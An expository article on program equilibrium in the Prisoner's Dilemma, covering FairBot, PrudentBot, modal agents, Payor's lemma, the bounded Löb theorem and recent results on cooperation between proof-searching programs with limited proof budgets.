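If two programs each search for a proof that the other will cooperate, Löb's theorem guarantees that both searches succeed. In the earlier examples, the same theorem prevented one program from trusting another with the gates of a dam and kept a proof-searching agent from crossing a safe bridge.

### Programs that cooperate only with copies

In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. J. V. Howard compares them to two good students working out the same sum. Both will reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The argument is controversial because two rational players may not think alike.

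Programs that read each other's code can check whether they are alike. McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 independently proposed CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula from recursion theory. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the program in 2004 and introduced the idea of a *program equilibrium*, a pair of submitted programs where neither author gains by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because each earns 2 points, while an author who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable between programs, although it isn't stable in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

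CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. If one programmer renames a variable or adds a blank line, the two programs defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule. The programmers must therefore agree on every character in advance. CliqueBot could instead contain a list of acceptable opponents, but then each programmer has to anticipate the other's program, and a person has to work out beforehand which programs are safe to include.

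### Two FairBots with different code

FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it, doesn't need such a list. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, the statement "FairBot cooperates" is a Henkin sentence, meaning that it is equivalent to the claim that it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and FairBot cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this. But CliqueBot also cooperates with exact copies, so the more interesting case is two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

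| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B | FairBot₂'s code |
| 2 | □B → A | FairBot₁'s code |
| 3 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | D1 and D2 |
| 5 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A and B | Löb's theorem |

Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. The argument depends only on what they do with proofs, so the programs can be written in different languages.

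Line 5 is the self-trust statement that if PA proves "both programs cooperate", then both programs cooperate. PA can prove this because the programs are written so that a proof of that sentence would make them both cooperate. PA can't prove the corresponding statement for "closing the gates in a flood is safe", because a proof would have no effect on the water.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows that two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no replacement program can earn 3 points against it. A replacement can earn at most 2, which FairBot already earns.

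### Why they don't both defect

The table shows that a proof of cooperation exists, so a search through all proofs will find it and both programs will cooperate. Mutual defection looks just as coherent, because both programs would defect if there were no proof to find, but whether a proof exists is a fact of arithmetic.

Copies of FairBot cooperate with each other because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. A program that instead defects exactly if it proves that its opponent defects against it will defect against a copy of itself, although it seems friendlier because it cooperates by default. The argument is the same, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean that both copies also defect when they have the same, sufficiently large proof budget.

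### FairBots with different axioms

The two FairBots don't need to use the same formal system. Suppose FairBot₁ searches for proofs in a system S₁, and FairBot₂ in a system S₂. If both systems contain PA, and PA can verify that they do, then a PA proof of B is also a proof in S₁, and a PA proof of A is also a proof in S₂. Lines 1 and 2 therefore still hold when □ means provability in PA, and the rest of the table follows.

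The two systems can even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one using PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. The false axiom doesn't affect this match, but it makes the first FairBot exploitable. An opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent will always defect, but this FairBot can use its false axiom to prove that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates too.

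### When the code is only partly visible

A more basic objection is that players rarely see each other's exact code. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup. LaVictoire and colleagues defend it as a limiting case, because players usually know something about each other. Levine expects program games to become a natural model as AI agents start doing business with each other, since they could be much more transparent than people.

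Duclaux and colleagues studied cases in between, where a program receives only a probability for each possible opponent. Suppose each author can always swap their program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then, if neither author randomises, any stable pair of programs leads to an outcome that is already stable in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

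They also ran experiments with eight programs and found sharp thresholds. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure of facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, mutual defection was the only stable outcome. At 48%, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs, but the experiments suggest that cooperation doesn't always require perfect access to code. Imperfect access does make cooperation riskier, because a defector that resembles a cooperator can exploit a version of FairBot that uses probabilities.

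### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2 points, although it could defect and earn 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of an unconditional cooperator, which may seem unfair, with the example of someone who has a cold and wants to go out. The virus could mutate into something much worse, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for staying mild. If people cared about the virus as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

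PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. Its other matches depend on the second condition.

- **CooperateBot** cooperates with DefectBot. PA+1 is sound, so it doesn't prove otherwise, and PrudentBot defects.
- **FairBot** defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 proves this. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that FairBot meets the second condition. PrudentBot therefore cooperates exactly if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot follows the same rule in return, so both cooperate, as two FairBots do.
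- **PrudentBot** itself would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, which would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The second condition holds again, and two PrudentBots cooperate.

If both conditions used PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against itself. PA can't prove that either FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

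Using a system higher in the tower for the second condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk. For example, PA+2 is the first system in the tower to prove that a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot as written therefore defects against this FairBot, while a PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the second condition would cooperate.

### Modal agents

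FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's rule combines statements of the form "PA proves φ" with "and", "or" and "not". Each φ can mention how the opponent acts toward the agent itself and toward a fixed list of simpler modal agents. It can also mention provability, so the rule can refer to PA+1, because PA+1 proves φ exactly if PA proves "if PA is consistent, then φ". PrudentBot's rule is therefore

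PrudentBot(X) = C ↔ □(X(PrudentBot) = C) and □(¬□⊥ → X(DefectBot) = D).

Modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves, for each player, that two opponents make the same move against that player, then a modal agent treats those opponents alike. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it treats a rewritten copy of itself differently from an exact one.

PrudentBot checks how its opponent acts toward a third player, DefectBot. A modal agent needs some check of this kind to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent X considers only how its opponent acts toward X, and suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X does, so PA can also prove that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X therefore cannot distinguish the two opponents, so it cooperates with CooperateBot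 as well.

### Every match has one solution

In a match between modal agents, each agent's move depends on what PA proves about the other agent. Substituting one agent's rule into the other's gives an equation for a single sentence p, in which p appears on the right only inside a □. The equation for FairBot against itself is p ↔ □p, while the one for Gödel's sentence is p ↔ ¬□p.

The fixed point theorem of provability logic guarantees that every such equation has a solution that doesn't mention p, and that PA proves all its solutions equivalent. The solution of p ↔ □p is "true". The solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so PA proves that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to that statement.

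To find the solution, one can use a kind of model named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. For these equations, the model is an endless row of levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each sentence is true or false at each level. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual, ⊥ is false everywhere, and there is one special rule:

□φ is true at a level exactly if φ is true at every lower level.

Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, including □⊥. It resembles a world in which PA is inconsistent. Level n resembles a world in which PA+n is the first inconsistent system in the tower. In reality all of these systems are consistent, so a sentence about a match is true if and only if it is true at all sufficiently high levels. PA proves the sentence if it is true at every level, and PA+n proves it if it is true from level n upward.

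Here is PrudentBot's match against FairBot.

At level 0, every statement of the form "PA proves φ" is true, so FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, and FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot.

**Level 1.** FairBot cooperates with an opponent if that opponent cooperated with it at level 0, and defects otherwise. So it cooperates with PrudentBot, which did, and defects against DefectBot, which didn't. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if two sentences were true at level 0. The first, "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot", was true. The second, "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot", was also true, because PA is inconsistent at level 0. So PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot.

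**Level 2.** PrudentBot's two sentences are also true at level 1, where PA is consistent and FairBot defects against DefectBot. Both agents cooperate again, and nothing changes at any higher level.

The last two columns show what happens if PrudentBot uses PA for both conditions. PrudentBot then needs the statement "FairBot defects against DefectBot" to be true at level 0, but the statement is false there.

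| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against FairBot | FairBot against PrudentBot | PA-only PrudentBot against FairBot | FairBot against PA-only PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | D | C |
| 2 | D | C | C | D | D |
| 3 and above | D | C | C | D | D |

This method always finishes. A sentence □φ is true at level 0, and once it becomes false, it stays false at every higher level. If no □ sentence in a match changes between one level and the next, none of them will change again. A match with ten different □ sentences therefore settles by level 10. LaVictoire and colleagues describe a Haskell program that efficiently calculates such matches. According to Duclaux and colleagues, A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in Lean in 2026, without limits on proof length. In the same year, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* presented a Lean formalisation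 of nine programs that search only proofs of limited length.

If a match settles by level n, PA+n proves which move each agent makes. The system PA+ω, which combines all the PA+n, therefore proves the outcome of every match between modal agents. PA+ω is still incomplete, but none of the sentences it can't prove or refute describes a move in these matches.

### No best modal agent

No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can single out one program's text for punishment. Modal agents can't do that, but Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to any modal agent being best against all the others.

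Modal agents can still punish each other for their moves against other agents. If X and Y make different moves against some modal agent Z, then another modal agent can cooperate with X and defect against Y by searching a high enough PA+n for a proof that its opponent makes X's move against Z. TrollBot, for example, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 points against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot earn 1.

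Considering only modal opponents also hides some weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit JustBot by checking for FairBot's exact code, cooperating with FairBot, and defecting against everyone else. But FairBot and JustBot make the same move against every opponent, so modal agents can't tell them apart. No modal agent exploits JustBot, so a ranking based only on modal opponents can't show that FairBot is safer.

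The remaining obstacle is an opponent that takes a long time to show it is willing to cooperate. For each number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates exactly if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. PA+K is inconsistent at levels 0 to K, so at those levels WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, as DefectBot does.

Any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot settles on that move at some level n. If K is at least n, X also defects against WaitFairBot_K at level K, because it cannot yet distinguish WaitFairBot_K from DefectBot. WaitFairBot_K then defects at every higher level, because it cooperates there only if X cooperated at level K. X could avoid this by using stronger axioms, but a WaitFairBot with a larger K would defeat the new version in the same way.

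Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there is a useful definition of "best". They consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since agents like TrollBot and JustBot seem unlikely to arise naturally. They haven't found a way to make that judgement precise.

### Several possible agreements

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only agreement worth looking for. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to games with more actions, where players may have to choose between several good agreements.

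Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet at the cinema or the theatre, and each sends a program to decide. Ann's program first looks for a proof that Bob's program chooses the cinema. If there is one, it chooses the cinema too. If not, it looks for a proof that Bob's program chooses the theatre, and if there is one, it chooses the theatre. If there is no proof of either, Ann stays at home. Bob's program looks for the same proofs about Ann's program, but starts with the theatre.

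| Level | Ann's program | Bob's program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cinema | theatre |
| 1 | theatre | cinema |
| 2 and above | home | home |

Ann and Bob both stay at home, although each program would have accepted either place. If both programs had tried the cinema first, both would have chosen it at every level. So proof-based agents can agree without exchanging exact code, but they may still need a shared convention about which agreement to try first. Barasz and colleagues list how to settle such conflicts as an open problem.

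### More than two players

FairBot's rule extends to groups. Let each member cooperate if and only if it proves that all the others cooperate, and let E be the sentence "everyone cooperates". If PA proves E, then each member finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so PA proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, everyone cooperates. However, a single DefectBot makes the whole group defect.

Cooperation through proof is harder for groups that have to divide something. Suppose three agents share a prize if at least two of them agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. For any split, some pair can do better by dividing the third agent's share between them. Proofs about each other's code don't determine which two will agree, and Barasz and colleagues leave this problem open as well.

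### Payor's lemma

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) uses a lemma by James Payor to give a shorter proof that a group cooperates.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
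| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the lemma in terms of trust. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and call the group trustworthy if a proof of x would make x true. The lemma's hypothesis is then that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy, and its conclusion is that the group cooperates.

The proof uses D1 and D2 but not D3. It also doesn't need the self-referential sentence S from the proof of Löb's theorem, although the agents' own code still has to refer to itself. As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes, the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, which covers any □ that satisfies D1 and D2. In S5, the logic of knowledge, Payor's lemma holds but Löb's theorem fails, because S5 proves □⊥ → ⊥ but not ⊥.

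Critch applies the lemma to three agents with different proof systems, each an extension of PA. Let □φ now mean that all three systems prove φ, and let E be "all three agents cooperate". Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E, so all three cooperate if all three systems prove it. This gives □(□E → E) → E, which is the lemma's hypothesis with E for x. By the lemma, all three agents cooperate.

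Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes several variations, including an agent that cooperates exactly if PA proves □A → B, where A is the sentence that the agent cooperates and B is the sentence that its opponent cooperates. If the opponent is FairBot, □A → B follows directly from FairBot's code. The agent therefore cooperates, PA can prove that it does, and FairBot cooperates in return. This proof needs neither Löb's theorem nor Payor's lemma.

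This agent is also unexploitable. If it cooperates, PA proves □A → B. PA can also prove that the agent's search succeeds, so it proves A and □A, and therefore B. Conversely, if PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so the agent cooperates. The agent therefore cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, so its rule is equivalent to FairBot's.

Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem are also closely related. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x when □ means provability. In PA, the hypothesis of Payor's lemma is therefore equivalent to that of Löb's theorem, and Payor came to think that his constructions echo Löb's. For agents that use PA, the advantage of Payor's lemma is a shorter argument. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that must first establish Löb's theorem.

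## Cooperation when proofs must be short

A FairBot that searches through proofs of any length exists only as a formula. A program must eventually stop searching and choose a move, so FairBot_k stops after trying all proofs of at most k symbols. Löb's theorem guarantees that there is a proof that two unbounded FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't limit the length of that proof, so FairBot_k might stop before finding one.

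### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Let □_k φ be the sentence that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Replacing □ with □_k makes Löb's theorem false. For example, PA proves that no proof of at most 1,000 symbols shows that 17 is even, since checking the finitely many texts up to that length verifies this. PA therefore proves "if there is a proof of at most 1,000 symbols that 17 is even, then 17 is even", without proving that 17 is even.

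In 2016 Critch found a version that does hold, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. It concerns an infinite sequence of statements p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on. A single proof has to cover the whole sequence, so checking one case at a time isn't enough.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose a single PA proof establishes □_k p_k → p_k for every k above some number. Then a single PA proof establishes p_k for every k above some number, possibly a larger one.

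The proof system has to meet four conditions, which Critch and colleagues state in this form:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It lets a proof introduce abbreviations.
- If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists in at most c·ℓ symbols, for some constant c.

The last condition limits the proof length needed to apply D1, the rule that PA proves □φ whenever it proves φ. The system must also be able to prove that the condition holds.

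The proof uses a self-referential sentence, as in the unlimited case. Let g be (log₂ k)², which is small compared with k (about 900 when k is a billion). Let L_k be a sentence equivalent to "if L_k has a proof of at most g symbols, then p_k".

| Line | PA proves, for every large k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L_k ↔ (□_g L_k → p_k) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □_g L_k → □_k p_k | explained below |
| 3 | □_k p_k → p_k | the hypothesis |
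| 4 | □_g L_k → p_k | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | L_k | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | □_g L_k | explained below |
| 7 | p_k | lines 4 and 6 |

For line 2, suppose L_k has a proof of at most g symbols. By the last condition, PA can prove in at most c·g symbols that this proof exists. Together with line 1, these two proofs give a proof of p_k. Its total length is a multiple of g, plus a multiple of log k for writing out k. For large k, this is less than k.

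Line 6 holds because a single proof of line 5 covers all large k. Substituting a particular k adds only some multiple of log k symbols, so for large k the resulting proof fits within g.

Critch's theorem also allows the hypothesis to use a limit f(k) instead of k, provided that f grows fast enough. A growth condition is necessary because a proof of p_k has to contain p_k, which takes about log k symbols to write. If f(k) is smaller than that, PA can prove that p_k has no proof of at most f(k) symbols. The hypothesis then holds for any series of statements, even "k ≠ k". To exclude this, f(k) should eventually exceed every constant multiple of log k. Critch and colleagues require only that it exceed some constant multiple, which is too weak, but their results use k or k/2 as the limit and so aren't affected.

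### Two FairBots with a budget

Let p_k be "FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself". If p_k has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so □_k p_k → p_k holds. PA can prove this implication for every k at once from the program's code. By the bounded Löb theorem, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate whenever k is large enough.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect. The usual reason was an infinite regress, in which the program must prove that it proves that it proves that it cooperates, which no proof of k symbols could contain. The sentence L_k avoids the regress because it refers to its own provability once, and the proof never has to expand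 that reference.

FairBot_k can also cooperate with programs that aren't copies of it. Roughly speaking, it cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with everyone whose cooperation is easy to verify, as long as the opponent's own cooperation is easy to verify too. If a program always cooperates, but its code is so tangled that the shortest proof of this has more than k symbols, FairBot_k defects against it.

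### Cooperating unless there is proof of defection

CUPOD_k, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. CUPOD_10 cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 symbols. With a limit of a billion symbols, CUPOD defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out the necessary proof by hand.

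CUPOD_k never exploits a cooperator, since it defects only after proving that its opponent defects. But when k is large, two copies of CUPOD_k defect against each other, as they do with unlimited searches. This happens because the bounded Löb theorem applies to defection here just as it applied to cooperation for FairBot_k.

Critch and colleagues think the same could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither knows enough about the other to predict defection. If they then reveal their inner workings to each other, each may become sure that the other will defect, and so defect too. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to consider adopting FairBot's rule before doing this.

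### FairBot_k against CUPOD_k

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot_k meets CUPOD_k, FairBot_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates. Exchanging C and D in one program's code gives the other's, which suggests that they make opposite moves. Since FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, opposite moves would mean the conjectured outcome. But the argument has a gap, because exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If C stands for 1 and D for 0, a proof about C needn't become a valid proof about D.

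In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a suitable proof system. They added two constants to PA, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. The exchange would leave a program's ordinary code number unchanged, so they also gave each program a name that the exchange turns into the name of its mirror image.

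In this system, FairBot_k's search succeeds exactly when CUPOD_k's mirror-image search does, so the two programs make opposite moves. FairBot_k therefore defects and CUPOD_k cooperates for every k, not just large ones. Both searches fail, even though the statements they try to prove are true. The argument depends on the symmetry between the constants C and D, so it doesn't automatically extend to systems in which they are fixed numbers.

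Duclaux and colleagues also replaced the last of Critch's conditions with a theorem. They proved that if φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, their system can prove this fact in at most p(ℓ) symbols, where p is a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is much weaker than c·ℓ, but it is enough for the bounded Löb theorem because the argument uses it only for proofs of about (log k)² symbols, and any fixed power of log k is eventually smaller than k.

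The Lean formalisation covers all of these results in about 159,000 lines, including 96,000 for the step with the degree-16 bound. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, and the work took about two months. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because Lean's kernel checks every proof, but they do have to trust the library of formalised logic that the project builds on and check that ten basic definitions express the intended concepts.

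### A mistaken example

One of the theorems in Lean refutes the claim by Critch and colleagues that DIMCID_k cooperates with CooperateBot, an example they had marked as easy. DIMCID_k is meant to avoid exploitation by defecting if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The claim seems plausible because CooperateBot never defects.

DIMCID_k defects against every opponent once k is large enough. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID_k defects against CooperateBot. Then "if DIMCID_k cooperates, CooperateBot defects" follows in a few more lines, because an "if" with a false condition is true. DIMCID_k would find this proof and defect. So a short proof that it defects would make it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem it does defect. The same argument works for any opponent because it doesn't depend on what the opponent does. The agent that took $5 instead of $10 made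 the same kind of mistake, since it relied on a conditional that was true only because of its own choice.

This also answers a question that Critch and colleagues left open. DIMCID_k doesn't cooperate with FairBot_k, so FairBot_k can't prove that it does, and the two programs defect against each other.

### Proving that a search has failed

All these results rest on searches that succeed, or on facts that a person can establish from outside the system. A program may also need to prove that another program's search fails. For any particular search, PA can do this by going through every candidate proof, but the resulting proof is enormous. One might hope that whenever a search of k symbols fails, a proof of at most k symbols shows what the program does next. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to rule this out:

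```
AntiBot_k(X):
    if PA proves "AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) = D"
       in at most k symbols:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

When AntiBot_k plays against itself, it searches all PA proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that it defects. If it found one, it would cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot_k defects. The statement "AntiBot_k defects against itself" is therefore true but has no PA proof of at most k symbols.

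The sentence about AntiBot_k resembles Gödel's sentence, except that Gödel's sentence is true but has no proof in PA, while the sentence about AntiBot_k has a proof that is too long. The effect is the same for an agent that must act after k symbols. This kind of incompleteness affects programs that always halt, even though PA proves the result of every match between them.

### How much longer?

Let Con(n) be the sentence that no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. PA proves Con(n) for each particular n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, traces the question of minimum proof length to Harvey Friedman, who proved in 1979 that any PA proof of Con(n) has length at least n^ε, for some ε greater than 0.

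The lower bound comes from adapting Gödel's argument to proofs of bounded length, as AntiBot illustrates. If AntiBot_k's search succeeded, PA would have a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot_k defects. By checking that proof, PA could also prove, in at most about k^d symbols for some fixed d, that AntiBot_k finds it and cooperates. Together these proofs would give a contradiction of about k^d symbols. So from Con(k^d), PA can prove in a few lines that the search fails and AntiBot_k defects. Any proof that AntiBot_k defects has more than k symbols, so a proof of Con(k^d) must have at least nearly k symbols. Writing n for k^d gives a lower bound of about n^(1/d).

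Pudlák raised the lower bound to about n/(log n)² for proof systems with a rule for naming an object after proving that such an object exists.

Friedman had also asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist. Pudlák showed that they do for a large class of natural theories, according to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017). *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) adds that a program can write these proofs in polynomial time, and that even a weak system can prove that the program always succeeds. This is an efficient counterpart of Artemov's selector proofs.

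Proving the consistency of a stronger system up to length n seems to be much harder. Pudlák conjectures that a system T has no polynomial-length proofs of these statements for the system formed by adding the axiom that T is consistent. For example, PA would have no such proofs about PA+1. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes what conjectures of this kind would mean for someone who accepts only a weak system and cares only about proofs short enough to write down. Any proof we could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she might still think it worth searching for longer contradictions.

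Pudlák points out that such a conjecture must be extremely difficult to prove, because it would imply that P ≠ NP, which is still unproven. P ≠ NP means that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly.

Duclaux and colleagues ask whether their system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, where "about" allows only small extra terms such as (log n)². They call this the *bounded consistency problem*. It matters to agents, and the known bounds don't settle it. The lower bounds don't rule out such a proof, but the polynomial upper bound doesn't guarantee one. Even an upper bound of 2n wouldn't, since the proof could be twice as long as the budget.

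### Matches that depend on the answer

DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and then plays the opposite of the opponent's move. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k has to prove that DBot cooperates, which means proving that its own search against DefectBot fails. If that proof fits within k symbols, then so does a proof of Con(n), up to small terms, for some n just below k. Whether FairBot_k cooperates therefore depends on the bounded consistency problem. Increasing k doesn't help, because it also lengthens the search that FairBot_k has to prove unsuccessful.

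The problem matters most for PrudentBot, which also defects against CooperateBot. The unlimited version uses PA+1 to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that searches for both of its proofs in the same system with the same budget k. When it meets a copy of itself, it has to prove that the copy's search against DefectBot fails. The two copies cooperate if that proof fits within k symbols and defect otherwise.

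| Match, both with budget k | The proof is too long | The proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against a copy of itself | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot_k | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot against CUPOD_k | D, C | D, D |
| FairBot_k against DBot | D, C | C, C |

So nobody knows whether this PrudentBot cooperates with itself, even though both copies always halt, their code is public, and PA can prove whichever outcome occurs. Running them would settle the question for a particular k, but the search would take far too long.

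Giving PrudentBot two length limits avoids the problem. Suppose it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and for a proof of at most K symbols that its opponent defects against DefectBot, where K is a large enough polynomial in k. The proof that a search up to k symbols fails then only has to fit within K symbols, and by Pudlák's upper bound it does. PA can also prove, for all k at once, that the longer search succeeds. The bounded Löb theorem then applies as it did to FairBot_k, so two copies of PrudentBot cooperate once k is large enough. FairBot_k can't use this method against DBot, because the search that fails in that case is FairBot_k's own.

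Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program's match with itself. They settled 69 and showed that the other nine depend on whether proofs of this kind fit within the length limit. One of the nine is CUPOD_k against CIMCIC_k, a program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Critch and colleagues had narrowed this match down to three possible outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues did not rule out any of the three, but they showed that which one occurs depends on the answers to two specific questions about proof length.

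### Equilibria among eight programs

To find out which programs are worth submitting, Duclaux and colleagues let two players choose from eight: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot_k, CUPOD_k, DBot and three others that simulate their opponents. The players could also choose randomly, with any probabilities. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the cooperator lost 1. For the matches that depend on the open problem, they assumed that the proofs don't fit within the length limit.

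The game has 21 basic equilibria, and mixing these in certain ways gives all the others. In 16 of them both players always cooperate, in four both always defect, and in the remaining one mutual cooperation occurs with probability 11/18. FairBot_k is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. All 1,000 populations started with random mixtures of the eight programs and ended up cooperating fully. When they assumed instead that the proofs do fit, 959 populations ended up cooperating fully, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

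The sharp thresholds found for players with partial knowledge of each other also depend on the assumption that the proofs don't fit. If they do, players who know enough about each other still reach full cooperation, but at some levels of caution it appears, disappears and reappears as their knowledge increases.

### How large must the budget be?

Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate when k is large enough, but nobody has calculated how large that is. The budget k must be at least the length of the sentence being proved, because the proof contains that sentence, which has to name both programs.

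The existing proof gives little practical guidance on how large k must be. With the degree-16 bound, line 2 of the table needs about g^16 = (log₂ k)^32 symbols. Even ignoring all constants, this fits within k only once k reaches 2^256, or about 10^77. A smaller g or a better bound would reduce this figure. The true threshold may be far lower, since these calculations show only what is sufficient.

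In September 2026, Levine listed a more general version of the question as an open problem. Suppose PA proves □P → P in k symbols. By Löb's theorem it also proves P, but how long is the shortest proof of P? The answer may depend on the length of P as well as on k. Levine asks for a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard system, which would let designers calculate a budget in advance.

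Levine also asks for an explicit threshold for two FairBots in a specific system. This requires proving, within that system, that k eventually exceeds the lengths of all the proofs used in the bounded Löb theorem. He suggests starting with an experiment that records the smallest budget at which two particular programs cooperate when using a weak proof system. Repeating this with longer programs would indicate whether the threshold grows polynomially with code length.

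Even if the threshold were modest, FairBot_k would still have to find the proof. Trying all texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. If a method could find a proof of at most k symbols in time polynomial in k whenever one exists, then P would equal NP.

Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could try a likely proof first. The bounded Löb theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so if both programs start with the proof that two FairBots cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that with a well-guided search, two FairBots could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer. Guessing the right proof in advance gets harder the more the two programs are allowed to differ.

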